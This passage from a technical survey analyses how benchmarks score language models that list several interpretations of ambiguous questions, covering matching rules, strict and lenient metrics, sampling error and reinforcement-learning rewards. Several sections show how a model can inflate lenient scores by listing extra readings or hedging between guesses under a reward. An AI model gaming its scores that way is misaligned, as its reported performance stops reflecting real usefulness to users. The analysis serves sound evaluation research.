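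| Prediction | "Greater Moravia" | "Holy Roman Empire" |
|---|---|---|
| "Greater Moravia" | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Moravia" | 0.67 | 0 |
| "Roman Empire" | 0 | 0.80 |

The best assignment pairs the first prediction with the first reference and the third prediction with the second, for a total of 1.80. Dividing by the two references gives a recall of 0.90, and dividing by the three predictions gives a precision of 0.60. "Moravia" is unmatched, so it adds nothing to recall and lowers precision. If the scorer had merged it with "Greater Moravia", precision would also be 0.90.

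Without the one-to-one rule, each prediction could count towards whichever reference it resembles most, giving a total of 2.47 and a recall of 1.23, even though recall cannot exceed 1. The error is harder to spot if the model gives only "Greater Moravia" and "Moravia". These are two names for one answer, so the model has found half of G, and the one-to-one rule gives a recall of 0.50. If both could count towards the same reference, recall would be 0.83.

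Taking the highest remaining score at each step does not always find the best assignment. Suppose one prediction scores 0.9 against the first reference and 0.8 against the second, while another prediction scores 0.8 against the first and 0 against the second. Taking the 0.9 first leaves only the pair that scores 0, for a total of 0.9. Matching the first prediction to the second reference and the second prediction to the first reference gives a total of 1.6.

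Zhang and colleagues avoid double counting more simply, by counting how many references have at least one match, so two paraphrases of the same answer count as one hit. But one prediction can still match two references. This is almost impossible with exact match, but a judge might decide that "a palace in Constantinople" matches both the city and the palace. One-to-one assignment would count it only once.

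Execution match mostly avoids this problem. Each comparison gives a yes or a no, the queries in G all return different results, and merging has removed repeats from P. Each prediction can therefore match at most one reference, and vice versa, so the scorer only has to count the matches.

### Matching answers or interpretations

The matching described so far compares answers, although the model may also have written an interpretation beside each one. Saparina and Lapata say it is very hard to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing for a given database, so they compare interpretations through their SQL queries. Answer matching also works for benchmarks such as Abg-CoQA, which have no written interpretations.

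The drawback is that a valid reading with a wrong answer counts as missing. When Saparina and Lapata gave the query-writing model *AMBROSIA*'s own complete list of written interpretations, it still produced every correct query for only 49.0% of the questions. A low all-found score in this set-up may therefore reflect poor SQL as well as missing interpretations.

The opposite error is pairing a correct answer with the wrong interpretation. Suppose a model lists both readings of the film request but swaps the queries, so that "the budget applies to both genres" comes with the query that limits only the thrillers. Both queries are in G, so the list gets full marks under answer matching and passes even a test of set equality. But a user who relied on either description would get the wrong films.

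In *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026) catch this error with a rule they call strict path consistency. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer for the interpretation that produced it. The rule penalises a model that gives the same answer for different interpretations, or that gives one interpretation the correct answer for another.

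Ziletti and D'Ambrosi tested models on AmbigQA by giving them two or three of the benchmark's own interpretations of each question and sampling three answers per interpretation. A question counted as a failure if fewer than 80% of these answers were correct. With two interpretations, at least five of the six answers had to be correct, so a model that repeated one interpretation's correct answer for both would get three right and fail. The five models' accuracy ranged from 25.0% to 47.3%. The models did not have to find the interpretations themselves, so these figures reflect their factual knowledge and their ability to answer each interpretation separately. To apply the rule to a model's own list, a scorer would first have to match its interpretations to those in G, the comparison that Saparina and Lapata avoided.

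People can also judge whether each interpretation fits its answer. Saparina and Lapata used this check on a model they had trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on one-to-one matching of answers. They took 30 ambiguous questions from each of two benchmarks, which gave 80 pairs of an interpretation and an answer from Abg-CoQA and 92 from AMBROSIA. Three annotators judged each pair. The interpretation fitted the answer in 90.0% of judgements for Abg-CoQA and 91.7% for AMBROSIA. All three annotators agreed on 81.0% of the Abg-CoQA pairs and 84.0% of the AMBROSIA pairs.

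These figures measure whether each answer fits its interpretation, not whether it is correct, because Saparina and Lapata told the annotators to judge the fit even if the answer was wrong. They argue that a wrong answer with a clear interpretation is useful, since the user can see what it refers to and reject it. But a vague interpretation can fit almost any answer. On Abg-CoQA the model sometimes wrote only "The question is ambiguous" and answered "Unknown", and on *AMBROSIA* it sometimes only reworded the question. An annotator could reasonably accept such a pair, although it would not help a user tell one reading from another.

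## Strict, lenient and partial-credit scores

The common scores are all computed from three counts: n, the number of interpretations in the reference set G; s, the number of entries in the model's list P after merging duplicates; and m, the number of matches between the two. For the hotel request, n is 3. A model that lists the star-rating interpretation and one invented interpretation has s = 2 and m = 1.

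| Score | Value for one request | In counts |
|---|---|---|
| Set equality | 1 if P = G, otherwise 0 | 1 if m = n and m = s |
| All-found | 1 if G ⊆ P (P contains all of G), otherwise 0 | 1 if m = n |
| At-least-one | 1 if P ∩ G is not empty (P and G overlap), otherwise 0 | 1 if m ≥ 1 |
| Recall | Share of G that is also in P | m / n |
| Precision | Share of P that is also in G | m / s |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 2m / (n + s) |

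F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. A model with a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3 has an F1 of 0.50, while the ordinary average is 0.67.

If the model returns no readings, precision is 0/0, so the scorer needs a rule. Counting it as zero is safest, because leaving such requests out would let a model raise its average precision by returning nothing whenever a request was hard.

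The formulas also assume that every match is a yes or a no. For text answers with partial similarity scores, the total similarity can replace m in recall and precision, as in the Silesia example. The three all-or-nothing scores still need a cut-off or a judge to decide what counts as a match.

### The order of the scores

If P equals G, then P contains all of G, so set equality implies all-found. If P contains all of G, the two sets must overlap, because G has at least one member. All-found therefore implies at-least-one. For any single request:

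set equality ≤ all-found ≤ at-least-one

The same order holds for averages over a benchmark, so if the all-found score is higher than the at-least-one score for the same outputs, there must be an error.

Neither implication holds in reverse. A list with all three hotel readings and an invented one passes all-found but fails set equality. A list with only the star-rating reading passes at-least-one but fails all-found.

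Recall lies between all-found and at-least-one. It is 1 exactly when all-found is 1, and 0 exactly when at-least-one is 0. F1 lies between set equality and at-least-one. Precision can be higher or lower than all-found because it depends on extra entries, which all-found ignores. When a request has only one valid reading, all-found, at-least-one and recall are the same.

### Published names

Papers use many names for these scores. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* calls the at-least-one score EitherInTopK, meaning that at least one of AmbiQT's two reference queries appears among the model's first k outputs, with k = 5. Saparina and Lapata call it single interpretation coverage, and *Probing Ambiguity* calls it One-Found.

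The all-found score is called BothInTopK or Coverage on AmbiQT. *ODIN* (2025), which describes a system that suggests several SQL queries to the user, uses the same names. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata call the score AllFound and define it as a recall of 100%. Their later papers call it full coverage. Xu and colleagues use requests that each have two reference readings, and they report how often a model returns both.

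AllFound, full coverage and BothInTopK ignore extra entries, so they are weaker than set equality. A model that listed every reading in G plus two invented ones would pass all three.

"Exact match" is a particularly confusing name because papers use it for different scores. In *SATA-BENCH* (2025) and *MuseBench* (2026), which include multiple-choice questions with several correct options, it means set equality. *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* (2026) calls the same score "exact-set accuracy", which is clearer. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025), which tests questions whose answer is a set of several items, reports "subspan exact match", an all-found score that gives credit whenever the predicted set includes every reference answer.

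*Probing Ambiguity* reports set equality as "perfect match accuracy", which requires that the predictions reproduce every reference result and that the number of distinct predicted results equal the number of references. Together, these conditions require P = G, because if P contains all of G and has the same number of members, it can't contain anything else.

The test covered 440 AMBROSIA questions, of which 131 were ambiguous and 309 had a single valid reading. One of the systems was IntentRL, which Saparina and Lapata trained by reinforcement learning to list interpretations. It found every reference for 362 questions, an all-found score of 82.3%. For 273 of those questions it also returned at least one extra result, so its results matched the references exactly for only 89, a set-equality score of 20.2%.

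### The hotel request as a worked example

Suppose five models answer the hotel request, whose valid readings are stars, reviews, and stars combined with reviews. One model lists only the stars, and another lists the stars and the reviews separately. A third lists all three readings. A fourth adds an invented reading about room prices to the complete list, and a fifth returns only the room prices. Applying the formulas gives these scores:

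| Model's list | Set equality | All-found | At-least-one | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Stars; reviews | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three; prices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Prices | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The same five lists average 20% on the strictest score and 80% on the most lenient. The two strict scores differ only on the list with room prices, which is complete but has an extra entry. The list with only the stars has a precision of 1. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata point out that a model that returns a single correct query has a precision of 1 whether or not the question is ambiguous. High precision therefore does not show that a model detected the ambiguity.

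The table uses macro-averaging, which scores each list and then takes the mean. *MuseBench* describes an alternative, micro-averaging, which adds up the counts over all requests before calculating the score. The five lists contain 11 entries, 9 of them correct, so micro-averaged precision is 9/11, or 0.82, instead of 0.75. Micro-averaging gives more weight to long lists in precision and to requests with many valid readings in recall. For example, a question with 40 readings would count as much towards recall as 20 questions with two readings each.

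F1 also depends on when the averaging is done. The average of the five F1 scores is 0.63, but computing F1 from the average precision and recall gives 0.67. *AMBROSIA* reports micro-averaged recall and precision, so its figures are not directly comparable with macro-averaged ones.

### Other kinds of partial credit

The Jaccard index, which both *SATA-BENCH* and *Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* use, divides the number of matches by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined:

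Jaccard = m / (n + s − m)

On Jaccard, the complete hotel list with room prices scores 3/4, and the list with only the stars scores 1/3. For a single request, Jaccard equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two metrics rank lists in the same order. Partly correct lists score lower on Jaccard, and the five hotel lists average 0.55, compared with 0.63 on F1.

*SPM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about scanning probe microscopy, has a harsher rule. A model's score is its recall if it selects only correct options, and zero if it selects any wrong option. The list with the stars and the reviews would score 0.67, and the complete list plus room prices would score zero. This rule suits tasks in which a wrong entry does real damage, but it is less suitable when the user can skip an irrelevant reading.

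Giving partial credit may change scores a lot without changing which system scores higher. In the video benchmark, replacing exact-set accuracy with the Jaccard index raised scores by a median of 9.2 points on questions about one video and 18.3 points on questions about several, but the ranking of systems barely changed. However, those questions had fixed answer options. A model listing interpretations can invent any number of them, so its scores may depend more on how the benchmark treats extras.

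Fixed options also let evaluators correct for guessing. If random selection has accuracy c and the model has accuracy a, the corrected score is (a − c) / (1 − c), which is zero for a model that only guesses. On the questions that span independent recordings, random selection got 4.47% of sets exactly right. An open-ended list has no comparable baseline because there is no fixed set of readings to choose from.

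### Recall when there are two valid readings

If a request has exactly two valid readings, a model can find neither, one or both:

| Readings found | All-found | At-least-one | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, recall is halfway between the other two scores. Averaging over requests preserves this relationship, so on a benchmark where every request has two references:

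mean recall = (all-found + at-least-one) / 2

On a benchmark where every request has two valid readings, recall adds no information if a paper already gives the at-least-one and all-found scores. Recall alone can't distinguish a model that always finds exactly one reading from a model that finds both readings for half the requests and none for the rest. Both have a recall of 50%, but their all-found scores are 0% and 50%. Subtracting the all-found score from the at-least-one score gives the share of requests for which the model found exactly one reading.

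In *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, the text-to-SQL model RESDSQL found at least one reading for 68.8% of questions that were ambiguous about whether to join two tables, and both readings for 0.0%. The paper does not give recall, but it works out to 34.4%, since finding one of two readings earns half credit.

AmbiQT always has two references, so the formula can be tested on its published results. *Probing Ambiguity* gives all three scores for two systems, each with and without access to the stored data. In all four cases, recall equals the midpoint of the other two scores to within rounding. AIR, the system the paper introduces, scored 86.2% on at-least-one, 43.9% on all-found and 65.0% on recall.

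The formula can also reveal inconsistencies. Saparina and Lapata compare IntentRL with their earlier system, DisambigParse, which lists the readings in words, uses a trained model to add missing ones and then writes a query for each. For IntentRL on AmbiQT, the midpoint of 84.7% and 49.1% is 66.9%, exactly the recall they report. For DisambigParse, the midpoint of 88.0% and 30.0% is 59.0%, but they report 58.5%. Rounding cannot explain a half-point gap, so at least one of the three numbers probably comes from a slightly different calculation.

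With more than two readings, the formula is only approximate, because a partly answered question with three readings has a recall of 1/3 or 2/3 instead of 1/2. On the 131 ambiguous questions in a test split of AMBROSIA, DisambigParse had an at-least-one score of 87.8% and an all-found score of 30.5%. The midpoint of those two scores is 59.15%, about half a point below the actual recall of 59.7%. These questions average 2.3 references and have at most three, so about 30% of them must have three.

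The percentages correspond to 115 questions with at least one reading found, of which 40 had all of them found. If recall is averaged over questions, it can be 59.7% only if, among the partly answered questions with three readings, those with two readings found outnumber those with one by four questions. Saparina and Lapata do not report this difference.

As the number of readings, n, grows, all-found and at-least-one scores give a less precise estimate of recall, because a partly answered request can have a recall anywhere from 1/n to (n − 1)/n. If every request has four readings, an all-found score of 20% and an at-least-one score of 80% are compatible with any average recall from 35% to 65%.

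### How the number of readings affects the scores

A simple model shows how strongly strict and lenient scores depend on n. Suppose a system finds each valid reading with probability p, and finding one reading makes the others neither more nor less likely. The chance of finding all n is p multiplied by itself n times. The chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected scores are therefore:

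all-found = pⁿ

at-least-one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

recall = p

For p = 0.6, they are:

| Valid readings (n) | All-found | At-least-one | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The system is equally good at finding a given reading in every row, but moving from two readings to four cuts its all-found score by almost two-thirds and brings its at-least-one score close to the maximum. Either score could therefore differ greatly between AMBROSIA (an average of 2.3 readings on this test split) and AmbigQA (about 4.3), even if a system found individual readings equally often on both. Set equality is at least as sensitive as all-found because it also requires that the list contain no invented readings.

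Published scores allow a rough check of whether real systems find readings independently. On the 131 AMBROSIA questions, DisambigParse finds each reading with probability p of about 0.597. About 70% of the questions have two readings and 30% have three, so independence predicts that the system would find all readings on about 31% of questions and at least one on about 87%. The actual scores, 30.5% and 87.8%, are not clearly different. Treating every question as having two readings would change the predictions to 36% and 84%, wrongly suggesting that the system finds only some of the readings more often than independence predicts.

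AmbiQT is a better test because it has 1,954 questions, each with two valid readings. Given the recall that Saparina and Lapata report, DisambigParse would find exactly one reading for about 49% of questions, and IntentRL for 44%, if finding one reading were independent of finding the other. DisambigParse actually did so for 58%, and IntentRL for 36%. With this many questions, random variation is unlikely to explain gaps of eight or nine points.

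The excess for DisambigParse could mean that finding one reading makes the system less likely to find the other, but a preference for certain readings would have the same effect. If the system found its preferred reading 81% of the time and the other 37% of the time, independently, it would find both for 30% of questions and at least one for 88%, which matches its results. Language models have such preferences. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata found that more than 97% of Llama3-70B's correct queries for attachment questions applied the phrase to both nouns.

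IntentRL's results could mean that its method trained it to produce readings together, or that some questions are harder than others, and these explanations can't be told apart from the summary scores alone. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a system finds each reading with probability 0.9 on the easy ones and 0.3 on the hard ones. Its recall is 60%, but it finds exactly one reading for only 30% of questions, compared with 48% if every question were equally hard.

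### When adding a reading raises the score

A model that is unsure whether a reading is valid must decide whether to list it, and the best choice depends on the type of score. Suppose reading A is certainly valid, reading B is valid with probability q, and no other reading is valid. The model can answer both A and B correctly, and it can list only A or list both.

If B is valid, listing A alone gives an F1 of 2/3, because precision is 1 and recall is 1/2. If B is invalid, it gives an F1 of 1. The expected F1 is therefore 2q/3 + (1 − q), or 1 − q/3. The same calculation for the other scores gives:

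| Score | Expected score for A alone | Expected score for A and B | Adding B helps when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set equality | 1 − q | q | q > 1/2 |
| All-found | 1 − q | 1 | q > 0 |
| At-least-one | 1 | 1 | Never; no difference |
| Recall | 1 − q/2 | 1 | q > 0 |
| Precision | 1 | (1 + q)/2 | Never |
| F1 | 1 − q/3 | (2 + q)/3 | q > 1/2 |
| Jaccard | 1 − q/2 | (1 + q)/2 | q > 1/2 |
| Recall, but zero for any error | 1 − q/2 | q | q > 2/3 |

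Suppose interpretation A is certain to be valid and B has a 30% chance of being valid. Adding B to a list that contains only A raises the expected all-found score from 0.70 to 1, but lowers expected set equality from 0.70 to 0.30 and expected precision from 1 to 0.65. A model tuned for all-found should therefore list B even if it is very unlikely to be valid, while a model tuned for precision should leave B out unless it is certain. Adding B doesn't change the at-least-one score here because A already guarantees a pass. If A might be invalid, adding B gives the model a second chance to pass.

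The thresholds for F1 and Jaccard also depend on what else is in the list. If G contains another valid reading that the model has missed, set equality is zero whether or not the model adds B. Under F1, adding B in this case helps when q exceeds 5/14 (about 0.36) instead of 1/2. A doubtful reading is therefore more worth adding under F1 when the list is less complete.

Xu and colleagues note that an all-found score, which counts only whether a model returns both readings, would reward a model "that adds every alternative it can think of". To counter this, they include requests with a single valid reading and limit the model to one main query and two alternatives.

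Adding entries to a list helps only if they include readings that the list lacks. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* found that tripling the number of outputs from T5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, raised the all-found score only slightly, except on questions with synonymous table names. Most of the outputs were small variations on the same query.

AIR tests the trade-off more directly. One call to a language model proposes the most likely reading, and another looks for an alternative and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. The system discards alternatives rated below a chosen threshold. *Probing Ambiguity* varied this threshold on the 440 AMBROSIA questions. Accepting every alternative gave a recall of 82.7% and a precision of 70.5%. Rejecting every alternative lowered recall to 72.2% and raised precision to 86.2%.

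F1 was highest, at 76.4%, with a threshold of 0.75. If the confidence ratings were accurate probabilities that an added query would match a reference, the best threshold should be about 0.5 or lower. The model may be overconfident, or it may often propose a valid reading and then write the wrong SQL for it.

None of the standard thresholds is right for every use. *Probing Ambiguity* argues that missing a reading can leave the user with a wrong answer and no warning, while listing an unnecessary one only adds a round of clarification. If c is the harm from missing a valid reading and d is the harm from listing an invalid one, the model should list B when q is greater than d / (c + d). When the two harms are equal, the threshold is 1/2, the same as for set equality. If missing a reading is four times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1/5. A benchmark score that weights errors by these harms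 would be more useful to a particular application than F1, but the harms are hard to estimate and differ between users.

### Sampling error

Many benchmarks have too few ambiguous questions to measure these scores precisely. DisambigParse's all-found score of 30.5% on AMBROSIA is 40 successes on 131 questions. Treating the questions as a random sample, the standard error is:

√(0.305 × 0.695 / 131) ≈ 0.040

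A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so the all-found score is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Xu and colleagues use the Wilson interval because it is more reliable for small samples and extreme percentages. It runs from about 23% to 39% for the all-found score and from about 81% to 92% for the at-least-one score of 87.8%. Reducing the uncertainty in the all-found score to 3 points either way would take roughly 900 questions.

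Comparing two systems on the same questions requires a different calculation. Suppose one system passes all-found on 40 of the 131 questions and another passes on 50. If the second system passes on the same 40 plus ten more, the difference is unlikely to be chance. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions where one system passes and the other fails, gives a p-value of about 0.002. But if only the first system passes on 20 questions and only the second passes on 30, the p-value is about 0.20, which is weak evidence of a difference. The overall scores are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the per-question results to tell them apart.

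These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but they aren't always. AmbiQT's column questions include up to three versions of the same Spider question, each with a different column replaced. A system that misunderstands the original question will probably fail all three, so the benchmark provides less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions would. One solution is to calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling groups of related questions instead of single questions.

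Results can also vary between runs. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata ran most prompted models five times. The standard deviation of recall and precision was between 0.3 and 1.2 points for most of them, but 4 to 5 points for CodeLlama. Repeating runs reduces this variation but not the uncertainty from having few questions. Neither includes mistakes in the reference sets, which can shift a score in the same direction however many questions or runs there are.

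### Which scores to report together

All-found and at-least-one are most informative together, because the difference between them is the share of requests for which the model found some but not all of the valid interpretations. Neither score penalises extras, so a paper should also report set equality or precision. Set equality is the better main result if the aim is a complete list with no extras. Precision is more informative if a few extras do little harm, because a list with one extra fails set equality just as a list with five does.

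The average number of distinct entries per list helps in interpreting a high all-found score. In *Probing Ambiguity*, IntentRL returned an average of 2.99 distinct results per question and AIR returned 1.76. The 440 questions averaged only about 1.4 valid readings, since 131 of them averaged 2.3 and the rest had one. IntentRL therefore had many more chances to find every reference by listing extra entries.

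Papers should also report scores separately for requests with two, three and more valid readings, because all-found and at-least-one move in opposite directions as n grows. If the groups are too small for reliable percentages, raw counts are still useful. A paper needs to state any limit on list length, how it treats empty lists, and whether it averages over requests or pools the counts. Publishing n, s and m for every request would let other researchers recalculate these scores and compare systems on each request.

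## Penalising invented interpretations, in tests and in training

All-found and at-least-one scores don't penalise extra entries, so a model that lists every reading it can think of will do well on both, even when the request is clear.

A model's all-found score can therefore rise even as a larger share of the interpretations it lists is wrong. When Saparina and Lapata raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high, its all-found score on AMBROSIA's ambiguous questions rose from 8.4% to 16.0%, but its precision fell from 53.2% to 45.7%.

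### Four remedies

The most direct remedy is to report precision on the ambiguous requests themselves. Precision doesn't identify the cause of a bad entry, though. In a sample of lists for conversational questions, Saparina and Lapata found some entries that paired a valid interpretation with a factually wrong answer, such as an answer about a different person. Such entries lower precision just as invented interpretations do.

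Another remedy is to add *control requests*, which have only one valid reading. A model that always lists three different entries can have a precision of at most 33% on them. In AMBROSIA, Saparina and Lapata get these controls with little extra work, because each written interpretation of an ambiguous question is itself a clear question about the same database. The benchmark has 2,965 of them for its 1,277 ambiguous questions. Xu and colleagues match their controls more closely. Each one differs from the ambiguous request only in the phrase that settles the choice, so they can trace a change in the model's behaviour to that phrase. Controls would still not expose a model that answers every clear request once but adds invented readings whenever it notices an ambiguity.

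Xu and colleagues also count *false alarms*, which are cases where the wording settles a choice but the model still offers the other interpretation or tells the user that the choice is open. In one control, the request said to drop districts tied with the tenth. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote only the right query, which gives a precision of 1, but its explanation called the choice open, so the response counts as a false alarm. Unlike precision, the false-alarm count ignores alternatives that concern some other choice.

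Finally, a benchmark can cap the length of the list. With a cap of K entries and n valid readings, a model that finds them all has room for K − n invented ones. For a request with two valid readings, Xu and colleagues' cap of three queries leaves room for one invented reading, and Saparina and Lapata's cap of five leaves room for three. A lower cap leaves less room for invented readings but makes a complete list impossible when a request has more valid readings than the cap.

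### When precision is unfair

Precision unfairly penalises a model for listing a valid reading that is missing from the reference set. Zhang and colleagues measured how often benchmarks that record one answer per question leave out other valid answers. They ran five search models 16 times each on 49,938 training questions, removed answers equivalent to the reference, and asked four other models whether the retrieved text supported the rest. They kept an answer if at least three of the four said it was supported. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the kept answers and accepted 96.

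The search found further valid answers for 27.6% of the questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning questions, and for 19.3% of those from Natural Questions. One question from another benchmark asks what the primary male hormone is derived from. The reference answer is cholesterol, but androstenedione, which the body converts directly into testosterone, is also defensible. If the reference for each affected MuSiQue question lacked exactly one valid answer, a model that always gave the full set would average only 86% precision.

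Incomplete reference sets also affect benchmarks built for ambiguity. For the Silesia question, which comes from Abg-CoQA, a model trained by Saparina and Lapata listed five rulers, all named in the full passage. No question in Abg-CoQA has more than four reference answers, so at least one of the five must count as an error. Some entries are debatable, such as the Piast duchy, since Silesia became that duchy and was not ruled by it, but a reader of the passage would hardly call the list invented.

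Xu and colleagues measure precision only on controls, which avoids this unfairness but does not penalise invented readings of ambiguous requests. Reporting precision on both kinds of request is more informative, as long as readers treat the figure for ambiguous requests as a lower bound.

### How IntentRL learns to list readings

These scores can also serve as rewards in training. *Reinforcement learning* has a model produce several replies to the same prompt, scores each one, and makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Saparina and Lapata used it to train IntentRL, starting from a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters.

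The prompt tells the model to reason about possible ambiguities before it writes its pairs of an interpretation and an answer: one pair for a clear question, up to five for an ambiguous one. The model generates 16 replies per question. A program extracts the answers from each reply, matches them one-to-one with the references, and computes a reward that depends on the type of question:

- for an ambiguous question, the reward is recall;
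- for a clear question, the reward is precision.

Training then favours the replies that scored above the average of the 16. It skips questions on which all the replies earned the same reward, since these give no reason to prefer one reply. The reward uses execution match for database questions and word overlap for Abg-CoQA, where a judge model's verdict would take longer to compute. The program never scores the interpretations, so the training questions need several recorded answers but don't need written interpretations.

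Under these rewards, an extra entry does not lower the reward on an ambiguous question, but on a clear question, adding one to the right answer cuts the reward from 1 to 0.5. The ratio of ambiguous to clear questions in training therefore matters a great deal. Abg-CoQA has 741 ambiguous training questions and 5,727 clear ones. Saparina and Lapata used each ambiguous question about 23 times, so that ambiguous questions outnumbered clear ones by 3 to 1.

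Suppose the model knows that answer A is right but cannot tell whether the question has a second answer, B. If the question is ambiguous, giving A alone scores 0.5 and giving both scores 1. If it is clear, these scores are reversed. Adding B raises the expected score whenever the question is more likely to be ambiguous than clear. In the 3:1 mix of ambiguous to clear questions, this is true unless the evidence in the question and passage favours a single reading by more than three to one. In the original data, where about 11% of the questions are ambiguous, a single answer is the better default.

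Saparina and Lapata's tests fit this calculation. When they trained on the original mix, the model found every reading for only 15.5% of Abg-CoQA's ambiguous questions, compared with 61.0% for their main model. On AMBROSIA, the figure fell from 74.1% to 9.2%. Precision on clear questions rose from 40.7% to 82.1% on Abg-CoQA and from 74.7% to 81.7% on AMBROSIA. They also reached the 3:1 ratio on Abg-CoQA by discarding clear questions instead of repeating ambiguous ones. The resulting model found every reading for 59.4% of ambiguous questions, and its precision on clear questions was 37.4%. Both results are close to the main model's, so the ratio seems to matter more than the amount of data.

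### What the training achieved

The table compares three versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model: one that is only prompted, one that has had supervised fine-tuning (training to reproduce reference replies), and IntentRL. Each cell gives recall, precision and the all-found score as percentages. The table omits the all-found score for clear questions because they have one reference each, which makes the score equal to recall.

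| Questions | Prompt only | Supervised fine-tuning | IntentRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBROSIA, ambiguous | 22.5 / 30.8 / 3.8 | 68.5 / 75.6 / 58.8 | 82.4 / 77.5 / 74.1 |
| AMBROSIA, clear | 22.0 / 18.8 | 77.7 / 74.7 | 88.7 / 74.7 |
| Abg-CoQA, ambiguous | 62.3 / 42.7 / 45.5 | 48.1 / 70.3 / 20.3 | 78.1 / 53.5 / 61.0 |
| Abg-CoQA, clear | 77.7 / 40.6 | 77.6 / 70.6 | 90.9 / 40.7 |
| AmbiQT, ambiguous | 20.5 / 27.2 / 9.3 | 32.9 / 51.4 / 9.1 | 66.9 / 58.2 / 49.1 |

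IntentRL has the highest recall and all-found score in every row. Its precision on ambiguous questions also rose from the starting point, although the reward for those questions ignored extra interpretations. The method also works on other models. After the same training, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached an all-found score of 69.5% on AMBROSIA, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B reached 71.8%.

The AmbiQT row shows the harder test, because both models were trained only on AMBROSIA. Supervised fine-tuning raised the all-found score to 58.8% on AMBROSIA, but the fine-tuned model scored only 9.1% on AmbiQT, no better than prompting. Saparina and Lapata conclude that it had learned AMBROSIA's typical databases and queries instead of how to find ambiguities. IntentRL's all-found score on AmbiQT was 49.1%. The two benchmarks share one kind of ambiguity, vague references to tables and columns, so IntentRL's result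 is not evidence that the skill carries over to kinds of ambiguity absent from training.

IntentRL gained much less on AmbigQA, where the model had to answer from memory. Its F1 on ambiguous questions was 13.6%, compared with 6.3% for prompting. A reward based on answers cannot add facts that a small model hasn't learned.

### Whether IntentRL recognises a clear question

Saparina and Lapata say that on Abg-CoQA the model "successfully recognizes when questions have a single intent". They base this on its word-overlap score of 84.4% and recall of 90.9% on clear questions. Neither score supports the claim, because both mainly reward including the right answer somewhere in the list.

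Precision on the clear questions was 40.6% before training and 40.7% after, even though training rewarded precision. Saparina and Lapata acknowledge a bias towards extra interpretations. If the published figure is an average over questions and no list has more than five entries, at most 28% of the clear questions received only the correct answer. The same model had a precision of 67.6% with an ordinary prompt that asks for one answer.

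The unchanged figure also reflects two opposite changes on clear Abg-CoQA questions. After training, the model found the right answer more often but listed more wrong answers with it. The first change raises precision and the second lowers it. Dividing precision by recall roughly separates the two, because it gives the average share of correct entries in lists that contain the right answer. This share fell from 52% before training to 45% after.

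On AMBROSIA's clear questions, precision rose from 18.8% to 74.7% after training and recall rose from 22.0% to 88.7%, so the share (precision divided by recall) barely changed, from 85% to 84%. Nearly all of the gain in precision came from writing correct SQL. The model already added few extra interpretations to these questions before training, perhaps because people wrote them specifically to rule out the other readings. The clear questions in Abg-CoQA conversations were not written that way.

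Even the AMBROSIA figure is in some doubt. If each reference can count only once, a recall of 88.7% and a precision of 74.7% imply that IntentRL gave the right result and nothing else for at least 180 of the 309 clear questions. But the later test in *Probing Ambiguity* found exact matches for only 89 of all 440 questions, clear and ambiguous, although its all-found score was close to the published one. The two tests may have used different settings, or Saparina and Lapata's precision may count repeated correct queries as separate successes, which would hide some of the extras.

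### Charging for every surplus answer

A reward can also charge for extras on every question. Zhang and colleagues did this when they trained A²SEARCH. A reply in the wrong format earns 0, and a properly formatted reply with no correct answer earns 0.1. Any other reply earns:

reward = 1 − α × (1 − F1)

The parameter α sets the size of the penalty for an imperfect list. The model cannot raise its reward by rewording an answer it has already given, because two synonyms for one reference count as one success out of two answers. Precision is then 50%, F1 is 0.67 and, with the chosen α of 0.4, the reward is 0.87 instead of 1.

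The size of α decides how readily the model adds a doubtful answer. Consider a question with one valid answer, where the model's best guess is right with probability p and its second guess with probability q. Adding the second guess costs α/3 if the first was right and gains 0.9 − α/3 if the second is. It raises the expected reward when q exceeds the following share of p:

| α | Add the second guess when q exceeds |
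|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% of p |
| 0.4 | 17% of p |
| 0.8 | 42% of p |

The same pattern appeared in training. With α at 0.2, the number of answers per question rose quickly, and at 0.8 it settled at almost exactly one. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.4 because it kept the number moderate.

The calculation concerns a question with only one valid answer, so it also shows that this kind of reward has a weakness, since it rewards hedging between two guesses as well as listing two readings. The 7-billion-parameter A²SEARCH gave several answers to 47% of MuSiQue's test questions, while Zhang and colleagues' own check found alternative valid answers for 19.7%. They interpret the high figure as sensitivity to ambiguity, but MuSiQue is also the hardest of their eight benchmarks for the model, and some of the extra answers are probably hedges. On AmbigQA the model gave too few answers, averaging 1.45 per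 question when the references average 2.1.

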